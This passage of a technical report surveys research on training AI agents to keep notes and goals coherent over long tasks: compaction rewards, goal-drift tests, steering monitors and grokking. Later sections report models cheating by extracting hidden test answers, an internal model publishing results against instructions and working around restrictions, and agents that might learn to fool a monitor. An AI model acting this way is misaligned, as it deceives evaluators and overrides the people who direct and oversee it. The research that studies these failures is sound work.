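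Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, trains its own model in a similar way. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving the final reward to every token in a chain of summarised segments. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, compares the trained model's summaries with those produced using a carefully tuned prompt. That prompt ran to thousands of tokens, listed nearly a dozen sections to fill in, and produced summaries of more than 5,000 tokens. The trained model needed little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. By Cursor's measure, training halved the error caused by compaction.

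That result comes from Cursor's internal benchmark, which outsiders can't rerun. Halving the error is also hard to interpret without knowing how large the error was. If compaction had lowered the agent's score by four points, better summaries would recover two. And a model trained to summarise from a one-line request might do unusually badly with a long prompt it has never trained on, which would make the improvement look larger than it is.

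Cursor's trained summaries were much shorter than the prompted ones, whereas CompactionRL's grew longer and more detailed during training. The prompts probably explain much of the difference, because CompactionRL kept a long list of required sections and Cursor dropped it. Either way, length is a poor guide to whether a summary contains what the agent will need.

### One score for several summaries

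SUPO uses an outcome reward, so it gives every summary in an attempt the same credit. Suppose the second of three summaries in the bird project doesn't mention the saved list, but the agent happens to notice the file in the folder and the project succeeds. Training then reinforces the bad summary along with the good ones.

CompactionRL reduces this problem with a critic, like the one used for the Linux terminal tasks. It treats the rebuilt context as the next moment of the same attempt, so the training software can compare the critic's predictions of the final reward before and after a summary. If the critic predicted a 60% chance of success before the summary and 30% after it, the drop counts against the summary. Without this link across summaries, GLM-4.5-Air's scores fell from 66.4% to 63.0% on software repair and from 26.2% to 22.5% on terminal tasks. CompactionRL's developers also ran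 their own version of SUPO on the same model, with about the same number of attempts and tokens, and it reached 61.8% and 21.3%. But the critic learns only from final rewards, so it needs many attempts before its predictions drop when a summary is missing something important.

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, look for a more direct signal. At the moment of compaction the full history still exists, so the training software can check what the summary changed. Their principle is that a good summary leaves the agent acting as it would have acted with the full history. Let $h$ be the full history, $\tilde h$ the compressed context, and $s_j$ everything that has happened since the compaction, up to token $j$. The "behaviour distortion" of a summary is

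$$D=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde h,s_j)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h,s_j)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they match. The sum covers the tokens the agent writes until the next compaction or the end of the task.

RECAP uses this comparison twice. First, a summary gets credit if it causes less distortion than the summaries that other attempts wrote at the same point. Second, each action after the summary gets credit equal to the logarithm of a ratio, which is the action's probability with the full history divided by its probability with the summary. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of reshuffling the photographs with the summary, but would have only a 5% chance with the full history. Reshuffling then gets $\ln(0.05/0.60)$, or about −2.5. If opening the saved list has a 10% chance with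 the summary and 80% with the full history, opening it gets $\ln 8$, or about +2.1. RECAP adds a small multiple of these credits to the usual credit from the final reward. It needs no extra attempts, because the software only has to score the same text a second time.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with a window of 32,000 tokens and up to three compactions. Each score is an average over four evaluation runs.

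| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| Final reward only | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| Final reward, plus credit for summaries | 56.7 | 47.9 |
| Final reward, plus credit for later actions | 60.3 | 47.1 |
| Final reward, plus both (RECAP) | 62.8 | 51.1 |
| Final reward only, 128,000-token window, no summaries | 63.8 | 55.5 |

RECAP beat training on the final reward alone by 4.6 and 4.3 points. On the search questions, it nearly matched an agent that kept its full history. On software repair, that agent scored 4.4 points higher than RECAP, so the notes still left out useful information.

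Better credit for summaries alone lowered the search score by 1.5 points and raised the software score by 1.1, both within the noise, which suggests that poor credit was not the main obstacle. It also made the summaries for search questions over 50% longer. The gain appeared only when RECAP also trained the agent to act on its notes. Writing and reading notes may be skills that have to develop together, though a few training runs with a small model aren't enough to establish that. The software result also depended heavily on the weight given to the extra credit. Of the four weights Jiang and colleagues tried, two gave scores of 46.3% and 46.5%, no better than the final reward alone. They chose the weight fairly, on a separate set of 100 problems, but such a small set leaves room for luck.

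The RECAP principle also has a weakness as a way to teach coherence, because its standard is what the agent would have done with its full memory. If that agent would have copied the stale results file, the ideal summary preserves the mistake. The principle may also discourage checking. An agent that remembers reading a file has no need to reopen it, so reopening it after a compaction counts as distortion. RECAP agents did make fewer tool calls, 19.9 instead of 23.4 per search question. The researchers suggest that the agents repeated less work, which is probably right, but repeating work can help an agent catch errors in its notes.

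The measure also stops at the next compaction, so it can't penalize a first summary for dropping a detail that matters only after the second. Only the final reward covers that loss, and long projects have many such details. Lu and colleagues' software agent could write up to nine summaries in one attempt. If each summary kept a given fact 90% of the time, the fact would survive all nine in only 39% of attempts.

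Keeping pieces of the original record may reduce that kind of loss. In *ECHO* (2026), the agent keeps its three latest turns and chooses up to eight older ones to carry forward, instead of writing a summary. *Self-Credit* (2026) explains that when an attempt succeeds, the turns the agent chose to keep receive extra credit. In the bird project, the agent could keep the turn in which it saved the list, and training could then reward both saving the list and remembering it.

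### Notes that serve the next task

Credit is easier to assign to notes when the agent uses them on several tasks, each with its own reward. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of tasks in the same environment. After each task, the model updates a short note, which the harness adds to the instructions for the next one. The note's reward is the average reward of the tasks that follow, plus a small bonus for correct format. Training compares this reward with the rewards of notes written at the same point in other attempts.

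For example, suppose two copies of the model each write a note after the first of four tasks. One then solves two of the remaining three tasks, and the other solves one. Each note's reward is the fraction of remaining tasks solved, 0.67 for the first and 0.33 for the second, so training reinforces the first note and discourages the second. Longer sequences don't weaken the training signal, because every added task adds another reward.

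One of the environments is a game called FrozenLake-Obscure, in which the model has to cross a grid without falling into holes. It moves by choosing A, B, C or D, but each environment assigns those letters to directions at random and doesn't reveal the assignment. A model that starts from scratch has to waste moves learning the assignment, which a good note would already contain.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on a single task from about 18% to 45%, and on the fourth task of a sequence from 28% to 76%. Some of the second gain comes from better play on any task. The growing benefit of experience is more telling, since the fourth task's success rate was 10 percentage points higher than a single task's before training and 31 points higher afterwards. The researchers report similar patterns in harder environments. In simulated science and engineering tasks, a trained Qwen3.6-27B clearly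 outperformed the newer Qwen3.8-27B and came close to the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max.

Chen and colleagues warn that this works only if the tasks make notes useful. If a model can get full marks on every task from scratch, training may turn into ordinary practice on separate tasks. The same presumably applies to compaction, because training gives an agent little reward for writing facts down if it can recover them all by rereading a few files.

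Notes are also easier to keep accurate in the game than in a research project. The letters keep their meaning for the whole sequence, so a correct note stays correct, whereas a note of the bird classifier's accuracy can go out of date as soon as the agent reruns the classifier.

### Accurate notes about flawed work

Comparing trained summaries with prompted ones gives clearer evidence about coherence than an overall score does, because it concerns a single artifact that anyone can read. Researchers could make the evidence clearer still by stopping a trained and an untrained agent at the same compaction, swapping their summaries, and seeing which continues better. If the trained agent's summary helped the untrained agent as much as it helped its author, training would have produced better notes; otherwise, the trained agent would mainly have learned to use its own notes.

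But good notes don't make the work they describe consistent. Cassano and Rush print a summary from a long attempt in which Composer had to make the video game Doom run on a simulated processor. After more than 100,000 tokens of work, the model condensed what it knew into about 1,000. The summary includes the user's goal, the fixes so far, and the fact that the game had not yet drawn a single frame. It also records that the agent had rewritten part of the simulator the user had supplied to run the game, though the user's request didn't mention changing it. An accurate summary carries a questionable decision like that into the next segment, where the agent is likely to treat it as settled.

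Final rewards in these experiments come from software tests, terminal tests, correct answers and games, none of which check whether a written conclusion matches an experiment. In the bird project, the hypothesis about the twenty rarest species was the agent's own idea, so the harness wouldn't restore it along with the user's instructions. It would stay in the agent's context only if each summary repeated it. If the grader measured only average accuracy, training would give the agent no reason to repeat it.

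## Goal keeping: what a final check does and does not teach

An agent can manage its files correctly and still forget what the user wanted. In the bird project, one agent might remember the question about the twenty rarest species but take its numbers from an outdated results file. Another might handle every file correctly but report average accuracy because it has forgotten that the question was about the rare species. Training that fixes one of these faults may not fix the other.

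*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective. An agent that openly drops its own hypothesis because the data rule it out hasn't drifted in this sense, since it is still answering the user's question.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) divides drift into two kinds. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from what the agent is reading, perhaps because a summary left it out. In binding drift, the goal and the thing it refers to are both still there, but the model has lost the connection between them. For example, the agent might read "the held-out test pictures" in its notes and take the phrase to mean its new shuffle, even though the saved list is still in the folder. Restoring the user's instructions after every compaction protects against commitment drift but helps much less with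 binding drift.

### Holding a goal under pressure

Menon and colleagues tested goal keeping with a simulated hedge fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before it starts) tells the agent to maximise profit and ignore carbon emissions. Each quarter the agent gets money to invest, a list of stocks and accurate growth forecasts. It also gets messages that press it to care about pollution. Profit and low emissions require different stocks, so the portfolio shows which goal the agent is pursuing. At step $t$, drift is

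$$GD_t=0.5-0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}}^{(t)}-B_{\text{other}}^{(t)}}{B_{\text{total}}^{(t)}}$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ the money in stocks that serve the competing one, and $B_{\text{total}}$ the whole budget. If the agent has invested everything, drift is simply the share in the wrong stocks. A portfolio split 80 to 20 in favour of the goal scores 0.2, and an agent that sells the wrong stocks returns to zero.

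GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drifted under the pressure. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Each newer model then spent 10 steps continuing a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. In a separate test, the researchers let a model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its system prompt to tell it to keep emissions low.

| Model | 30 steps under pressure | After taking over a drifted run | After its own goal was reversed |
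|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Almost no drift | Recovered consistently | Switched |
| GPT-5-mini | Almost no drift | Recovered consistently | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Almost no drift | Usually saw the right goal but pursued it poorly | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Almost no drift | Usually saw the right goal but pursued it poorly | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Almost no drift | Continued the drift | Switched |
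| Qwen3-235B | Almost no drift | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal |

In a harder version, the system prompt set low emissions as the first goal and profit as the goal once the fund's emissions fell below a limit. GPT-4o-mini ran the 32-step first phase and ten steps beyond it, and then the newer models took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognised that the goal was now profit and put new money into profitable stocks, but they kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited, which conflicted with that goal. An agent makes a similar mistake when it restates the rare-species question at the top of a report but leaves last week's table of average accuracy underneath.

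Some of this apparent drift came from unclear instructions. In the simpler takeover test, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when explicitly told that existing investments counted as part of the budget. The task also mattered. Most of the newer models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drift when they had to order a hospital queue by insurance status. The experiments were small, with ten runs per setting for the stock task and five for the hospital task.

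They also compare finished models, which differ in size, data and every stage of training, so GPT-5.1's resilience can't be credited to whole-task training or to any other method. The gap between the thinking and standard versions of Gemini and Claude probably reflects how much the model reasoned before acting rather than how it was trained, because the researchers called both versions of each model under the same name and only switched extended reasoning on or off.

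The takeover test would be more informative if researchers ran it on copies of one model trained in different ways. Whole-task training might improve results on the test, because during training the model can earn reward by recovering from its own mistakes.

Drift may also have causes that better memory wouldn't fix. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents had to build software features while obeying a constraint in the system prompt. They were more likely to break the constraint when it conflicted with values the model had learned in training. These agents may still have remembered the constraint when they broke it.

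### When a subgoal takes over

Agents can also drift without any outside pressure. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. It gives examples in which each action looks reasonable on its own. In one, an agent's first search identifies the actress it needs for the next step of a question, but the agent spends three more searches on the same film. In another, an agent assigned to verify answers keeps rejecting good ones, which makes the team revise repeatedly and can turn a success into a failure.

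Their remedy is a second model that watches the first and can interrupt it. At each step, this steering agent makes a quick yes-or-no judgement about whether stepping in would matter. If so, it reasons at more length and writes an intervention. Reinforcement learning trains only the steering agent, while the agent doing the task stays fixed.

To produce the training signal, the software goes back to a moment in an earlier attempt, samples several interventions and runs each through to the end of the task. It also runs the task from that moment with no intervention. If $\bar R_j$ is the average final reward after intervention $j$ and $b$ is the average without one, the advantage is

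$$A_j=\frac{\bar R_j-\mathrm{mean}(\bar R_1,\ldots,\bar R_G,b)}{\mathrm{std}(\bar R_1,\ldots,\bar R_G,b)}$$

Suppose the average reward is 0.25 when the agent is left alone, and 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 after four interventions. The five averages have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the interventions' advantages are +1.75, +0.5, −0.75 and −0.75, and training discourages the two that left the average reward unchanged.

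Shen and colleagues compared steering with two common ways of keeping an agent on track, in which the second model either writes a plan beforehand or reviews the result at the end. The agent answered questions by searching Wikipedia, and was scored on how well the words of its answer matched an accepted one. Without help, it averaged 42.7 over seven sets of questions.

| Role of the second model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
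|---|---|---|
| Planning before the task | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| Reviewing at the end | 41.6 | 44.9 |
| Steering during the task | 44.5 | 49.4 |

The trained steering agent intervened about once per question. It raised the scores of three agents it had never trained with by 6 to 16 points. In a team of five agents, steering at every handover lowered the score by 7.1 points before training and raised it by 5.3 points afterwards. An outcome reward can therefore teach a model to make useful corrections partway through a task.

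It is less certain that those corrections restored a lost goal. The researchers scored the answers but did not measure drift, and the steering agent was a newer, stronger model than the one it supervised. When the steering agent intervened as often as possible, the gain for a single agent grew to 17.1 points, which suggests that it was also doing some of the searching agent's reasoning. Because the reward depended on the answers, the steering agent learned to correct only drift that made answers worse.

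### What the check pays for

The same limit applies to an agent trained directly on whole tasks. Suppose the grader for the bird project reruns the classifier and compares its average accuracy with the table in the report. An agent could report a correct table, conclude that the new method helps with rare species without having measured accuracy on them, and still pass. It would get the same reward as an agent whose conclusion followed from its results.

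Simple arithmetic shows how much the check matters. Suppose half of the attempts in a large group are coherent and pass the check with probability $p_c$, while the other half are incoherent and pass with probability $p_i$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the coherent attempts get an average advantage of

$$\bar A_{\text{coherent}}=\frac{p_c-p_i}{2\sigma}$$

With pass rates of 60% and 10%, this is about +0.52, so training strongly favours coherence. With 60% and 50% it is only +0.10, and with equal rates it is zero. If careful attempts run out of time more often and pass less often than careless ones, the number is negative and training discourages care.

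This explains why the AppWorld agent of Chen and colleagues learned to look up facts instead of assuming them. If it reminded the wrong people, it failed a test. Checks differ greatly in how often they allow lucky passes, which were very rare in *Composition-RL*'s linked mathematics problems but common in *FeatureArc*. In *FeatureArc*, a reward based on the last stage's tests would have reinforced many features that failed as a whole.

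One response is to check the evidence as well as the answer. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, trained agents on questions that need several linked facts. For example, to find the city where a museum's founder was born, an agent might need one passage that names the founder and another that gives her birthplace. The agent searches, reads, checks claims against the text and submits an answer with a list of the passages that support it. It earns a reward of 1 only if the answer is right and the list is complete and correct.

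Even this stricter reward doesn't show which of a dozen decisions led to the missing passage. To test a decision, the method, called PCCC-RL, restores the search tools to their state before it, takes the chosen action in one copy and a different action in another, and has the same model finish both. The difference in final reward, $D$, is a sample of the decision's effect.

Replaying every decision would cost too much, so a predictor gives each one a provisional credit $d$, and the software replays only some of them, each with a known probability $q$. The corrected credit is

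$$\hat\Delta=d+\frac{S}{q}\,(D-d)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the software replayed the decision and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the predictor gives a search a credit of 0.2, but the search in fact always turns a failure into a success, so $D=1$. With $q=0.25$, the credit is 3.4 a quarter of the time and 0.2 otherwise, which averages to 1. The average is right even though the prediction was poor, but single credits can be far too large, and this makes training noisier.

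The table gives the percentage of questions with both a right answer and the right evidence, averaged over eight training runs.

| Training | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.3 | 22.9 |
| GRPO with the strict final reward | 49.3 | 29.5 |
| Same replay access, without the correction | 52.5 | 33.0 |
| PCCC-RL | 56.7 | 36.8 |

The strict reward alone raised both scores by about 6 points, and better credit assignment added about 7 more. About 4 of those 7 points came from the correction, since the method with the same replay access but no correction scored about 4 points lower. C3, a replay method that assigns credit differently, came within a point of PCCC-RL on both sets of questions, so this correction isn't the only way to make good use of replays. All the reinforcement learning methods in the main comparison used the strict final reward, so these results can't show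 how much worse an agent would do if it were rewarded for the answer alone.

After training, Meng and colleagues also edited the evidence to see whether the agents' answers changed with it. In one example, they removed the passage that gave the founder's birthplace. An agent trained with the same replay access but without the correction still named the city and cited the remaining passage, which doesn't mention it. The PCCC-RL agent replied that the evidence didn't give her birthplace. Across four kinds of edit that changed what the evidence supported, PCCC-RL agents responded correctly 69% of the time and the comparison agents 64%. Even agents rewarded for complete evidence often gave answers that the edited evidence no longer supported.

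Researchers could use the same test on whole projects. For the bird project, they could replace the results file with one in which accuracy on the rare species falls, then have the agent write its report again. An agent that still announced an improvement would fail, however polished the report. But such a check has to be accurate. Corrupting 20% of the claim-checking tool's labels lowered PCCC-RL's score on MuSiQue from 36.8% to 30.2%.

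### Persistence towards the wrong goal

An agent that has learned to keep going may pursue something the user didn't ask for. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some attempts, the model extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the problem.

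The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and figures above 270 hours are far beyond the tests' reliable range. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR also judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

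The range shows how much a grader that checks only final scores could miss. If these had been training tasks with such a grader, the cheating attempts would have earned full reward. Those attempts did not keep to the user's goal, but some may still have been coherent in a narrow sense, because an agent can spend many steps pursuing a hidden answer and use everything it finds consistently. METR's results don't establish why the model cheated, and METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often models cheat.

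OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related problem in an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around it. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to share its results only inside the company, but the task came with public instructions to publish them, and the model followed those. It kept to a goal from its working material and overrode the one from its user.

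OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that reviews the whole attempt. It reasoned that each action can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long attempts, and that training them to remember produced a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts". A leading developer is therefore reporting first-hand that training can improve goal keeping. But OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement and doesn't describe the training, which might have used whole tasks, short memory exercises or both. It also doesn't establish that reinforcement learning on long tasks caused the persistence.

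A monitor that reads whole attempts could in principle become part of the reward, so that an agent would lose reward for abandoning the user's goal even when its final result passed. This would lower $p_i$ more than it would raise $p_c$ toward 1, which is the change needed according to the arithmetic. But the agent might learn to satisfy the monitor instead of keeping to the goal. METR warns that models may get better at evading such systems as training continues, and it credits OpenAI for not training against the model's private reasoning. In the bird project, an agent trained against a monitor might keep writing "twenty rarest species" in its notes while it optimised average accuracy.

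## Whether coherence could improve abruptly once it is trained for

If developers started grading whole projects for consistency, agents might improve a little with every update, or they might keep failing for months and then suddenly succeed. If sudden success is likely, the failures of today's agents are a poor guide to how well next year's will perform.

A reported jump can be sudden learning during a training run, a large improvement from one release to the next (however smoothly training went), or a sharp rise in a score while the model itself improves steadily. The score is best considered first because it affects how the other evidence looks.

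### When steady progress looks like a jump

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the $p^T$ formula around to ask how long a task a model can complete half the time if it gets each step right with probability $p$. Setting $p^H=0.5$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon in steps:

$$H_{0.5}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Horizon in steps | Success on a 100-step task |
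|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 34 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.995 | 138 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 90% |

When $p$ is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the horizon. Extending the horizon from 64 steps to 128 requires only about half a percentage point more accuracy per step, from 98.9% to 99.5%. Someone who tracked only single-step accuracy would think progress had nearly stopped, even though the horizon had doubled.

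By the same arithmetic, one neglected weakness can cause most projects to fail. Suppose a project has ten stages and ten handovers. The agent does the work of each stage correctly 98% of the time, but carries the goal and the files through each handover correctly only 80% of the time. It completes 9% of projects. Raising its reliability within stages to 99.5% would increase that to only 10%, while raising its reliability at handovers to 95% would increase it to 49%. If developers have been training the stages and ignoring the handovers, a moderate gain in coherence could abruptly raise the share of projects that agents complete.

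### Accuracy that falls as the task goes on

The formula assumes that $p$ stays the same throughout a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or prior knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to many common words. At each turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant per-turn accuracy of about 95.5% would produce that result, but the model's first-turn accuracy was well above this, so its accuracy must have fallen in later turns.

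Accuracy falls partly because the history gets longer and partly because it contains the model's own mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues edited the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a clean history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, though the largest models hardly declined. Adding more errors to the history lowered accuracy further, even for the largest models. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that the model continues the pattern in its history, including a pattern of errors.

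Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering, and were trained with reinforcement learning, didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made them produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. A more mundane explanation is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history, and they worked out each turn without using their previous answers. Removing old turns from the history also helped models that don't reason at length, which makes that explanation more plausible.

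This resistance is useful, but it falls short of coherence. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. A model can therefore score perfectly at turn 100 and still give the wrong sum, just as an agent can analyse the reshuffled bird photographs without making a new mistake. Telling models to recheck the running total at every turn didn't solve the problem, because they used up their context sooner or made new errors in the recheck.

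The largest differences appeared when a model had to add up many numbers in one turn. The researchers measured the longest list each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 could add only about six numbers when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning version, could add over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. By the formula, that fivefold gap corresponds to a difference of about 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step. These were the leading models of 2025, and they differ in much more than their training on long tasks. R1 also had room to write out its working, which probably explains most of its advantage over V3.

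Self-conditioning could make real improvement abrupt, not just the score. If one error ruins a task, later errors make no difference. But an agent on a research project can often fix a mistake, and then it matters how many more the mistake has caused. Suppose each uncaught mistake leads to $m$ further mistakes on average. Counting those that follow from the follow-ups, the total is

$$1+m+m^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-m}$$

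Each original mistake becomes ten in total when $m=0.9$, but only two when $m=0.5$. An agent that learned to stop building on doubtful results could therefore eliminate most of its errors without becoming more careful at any single step. Sinha and colleagues estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures they examined on three agent benchmarks resembled self-conditioning, though they note that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

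### Long plateaus and sudden success

The clearest case of a jump during training comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *OMEGA*. It adapts an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model has to write the factory as a program in a language the researchers invented, so it can't have seen solutions before. In one family of problems, the factory must accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

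Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed these problems in all 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress because there were no successes to reinforce. Giving partial credit for each test passed helped at first, but the gains levelled off after about 100 updates, with almost no complete solutions. Training succeeded when it started with partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 updates after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this pattern of long stagnation followed by sudden mastery grokking.

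Sun and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. The curve would also look sudden if the model had been improving all along. Suppose, as in the simplest models of this kind of learning, that the success rate $p$ grows in proportion to both successes and failures:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=k\,p(1-p)$$

The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, then grow by the same factor with every update. Getting from 0.01% to 1% takes about as long as getting from 1% to 50%, but the first half of that progress is barely visible on an ordinary chart. Each update used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.5% would have given the model about four successes to learn from. Plotting the odds on a logarithmic scale would help show whether the model suddenly discovered how to succeed or improved steadily from rates too low to see.

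The warm-up failed on a harder family of problems, where partial credit rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. Practice on easier families could replace the warm-up, but only if they resembled the target. Practice on matching patterns of colours led to near-complete mastery of the original problems, while practice on an about equally difficult family that treats colours as binary digits did not. For research agents, this suggests that short exercises would prepare a model for whole projects only if they contained the same kind of connection between stages.

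A second set of problems asked for programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model trained on a mix of problems that each had one complication, such as a rotating box, a moving box or gravity. Around update 200, its success rate jumped from near zero to about 70%. It then solved 60 to 70% of problems that joined two complications it had practised only separately. This result favours subtask training and contrasts with the poor results on combined problems in *OMEGA*. Sun and colleagues argue that a program can handle gravity and a moving box by including code for each, whereas the mathematics problems in *OMEGA* required a new way of reasoning. The model still solved almost none of the problems in which balls needed a special starting position to bounce in a repeating pattern.

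In both cases, the problems within a family were similar enough that one insight could help solve hundreds of them at once. Research projects have less in common. An agent might learn each habit suddenly, but if it learned to handle data splits, results files and abandoned hypotheses in different months, its average coherence over many projects could still rise smoothly.

### When gaps between tasks cause plateaus

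The spacing of the training tasks may determine which kind of curve appears. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a very small model. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.) The model starts in some state and has to apply $L$ instructions in order, each of which changes the state. It already performs any single instruction almost perfectly, but it has to learn which instruction in the prompt belongs to the current step. It is rewarded only for a correct final state.

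The setup is a small version of this report's problem, because the model has every skill it needs and fails only by looking up the wrong thing. For short series, rewarding only the final state is enough to teach the lookup. Beyond a critical length, the useful signal at the start of training shrinks exponentially as the series gets longer, because almost every success is a lucky guess. Supervised training that shows the model each intermediate state avoids this problem.

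Huang and colleagues then consider training on a mixture of lengths, each $R$ times the one before. No one schedules the lengths, unlike in the curriculum of Motwani and colleagues, but the model still learns the short ones first. Say that it has mastered a length when it succeeds 99% of the time, and that progress on a length is visible once it succeeds 1% of the time. Let $d$ be the number of possible states, $\eta$ the learning rate, $L_{\max}$ the longest length and $C$ the shortest. When $R$ is very large, the wait between mastering one length and visible progress on the next is

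$$T_{\text{wait}}=\tilde\Theta\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\right)d^{\,C-1}$$

When $R$ is moderate, the wait is at most

$$T_{\text{wait}}\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\right)d^{\,\frac{CR}{C+R}-1}$$

The symbols $\tilde\Theta$ and $\tilde O$ mean "about as large as" and "at most about as large as", ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. In both cases, once progress on a length is visible, mastery of that length follows quickly.

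The spacing between lengths can strongly affect the second factor. When $C=4$ and $d=100$, the factor is about 5 if each length is twice the last, 100 if each is four times the last, and a million if the gaps are very large. These values are not predictions of how many updates a model would need, because the theorem describes how waiting times grow as $d$ increases.

The reason is that a long series needs a very reliable lookup. Training on short series keeps making the lookup more reliable even after the model gets nearly all of them right, but this improvement doesn't show in the scores. If the next length is only twice as long, the model soon begins to succeed at it, which gives it a new source of reward. If the next length is a hundred times as long, the lookup has to keep improving for a long time before the model genuinely succeeds even once. The researchers saw the same pattern when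 they trained a model to multiply numbers. The model moved steadily from easy to hard when the range of number sizes was gradual, but with only a few widely separated sizes, it made no progress on the larger numbers for long periods and then either improved abruptly or stayed stuck.

On this account, a jump is mostly a sign of badly spaced training tasks. A developer who can choose the tasks would want to avoid the plateau, and doing so would also avoid the jump. In the replication experiment, the time limit was lengthened in moderate steps and the gains were gradual, as expected on this account. But the comparison is only a loose one, because the theorem assumes perfect skill at single steps and one lookup rule that works at every length, while a twelve-hour project involves decisions that never come up in a two-hour one.

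### A robot that learned to cause errors

Training can also speed up after a bad habit disappears. In *EmbodyAgent*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to control a simulated robot arm by writing short Python programs. The model can request camera images, move the arm, look at the result and write another program. Before this training, it failed all 100 test cases. It solved 14 after learning to imitate a stronger model, and 84 after 64 rounds of reinforcement learning.

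Program errors became much more common in the middle of that run. They spiked briefly in rounds 6 and 7, but in rounds 11 to 20 fewer than five of every 100 test attempts failed with a program error. That number rose sharply from round 21 and stayed between 63 and 69 from round 24 to round 32. Test successes fell from 40 to 34. The error messages stayed in the agent's history, and later programs became more likely to fail too, much as wrong totals led to more wrong totals in the adding task.

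The reward helped spread the habit. A success earned 1 point minus 0.05 for each program that crashed, while a failure without crashes usually earned 0. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed after three crashes each, and the other six fail without crashes. The successes earn 0.85 and get an advantage of about +1.6, while the failures get about −0.5. The update therefore makes everything in the successful attempts more likely, including the programs that crashed.

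After round 33 the errors became less common, and by round 64 only 14 test attempts in 100 failed that way. The researchers changed nothing during the run, and the penalty for crashes and the rules for discarding hopeless attempts had been in place since the first round. Dai and colleagues credit these measures with the recovery, but their effect is uncertain, because they didn't prevent the surge and every run used them.

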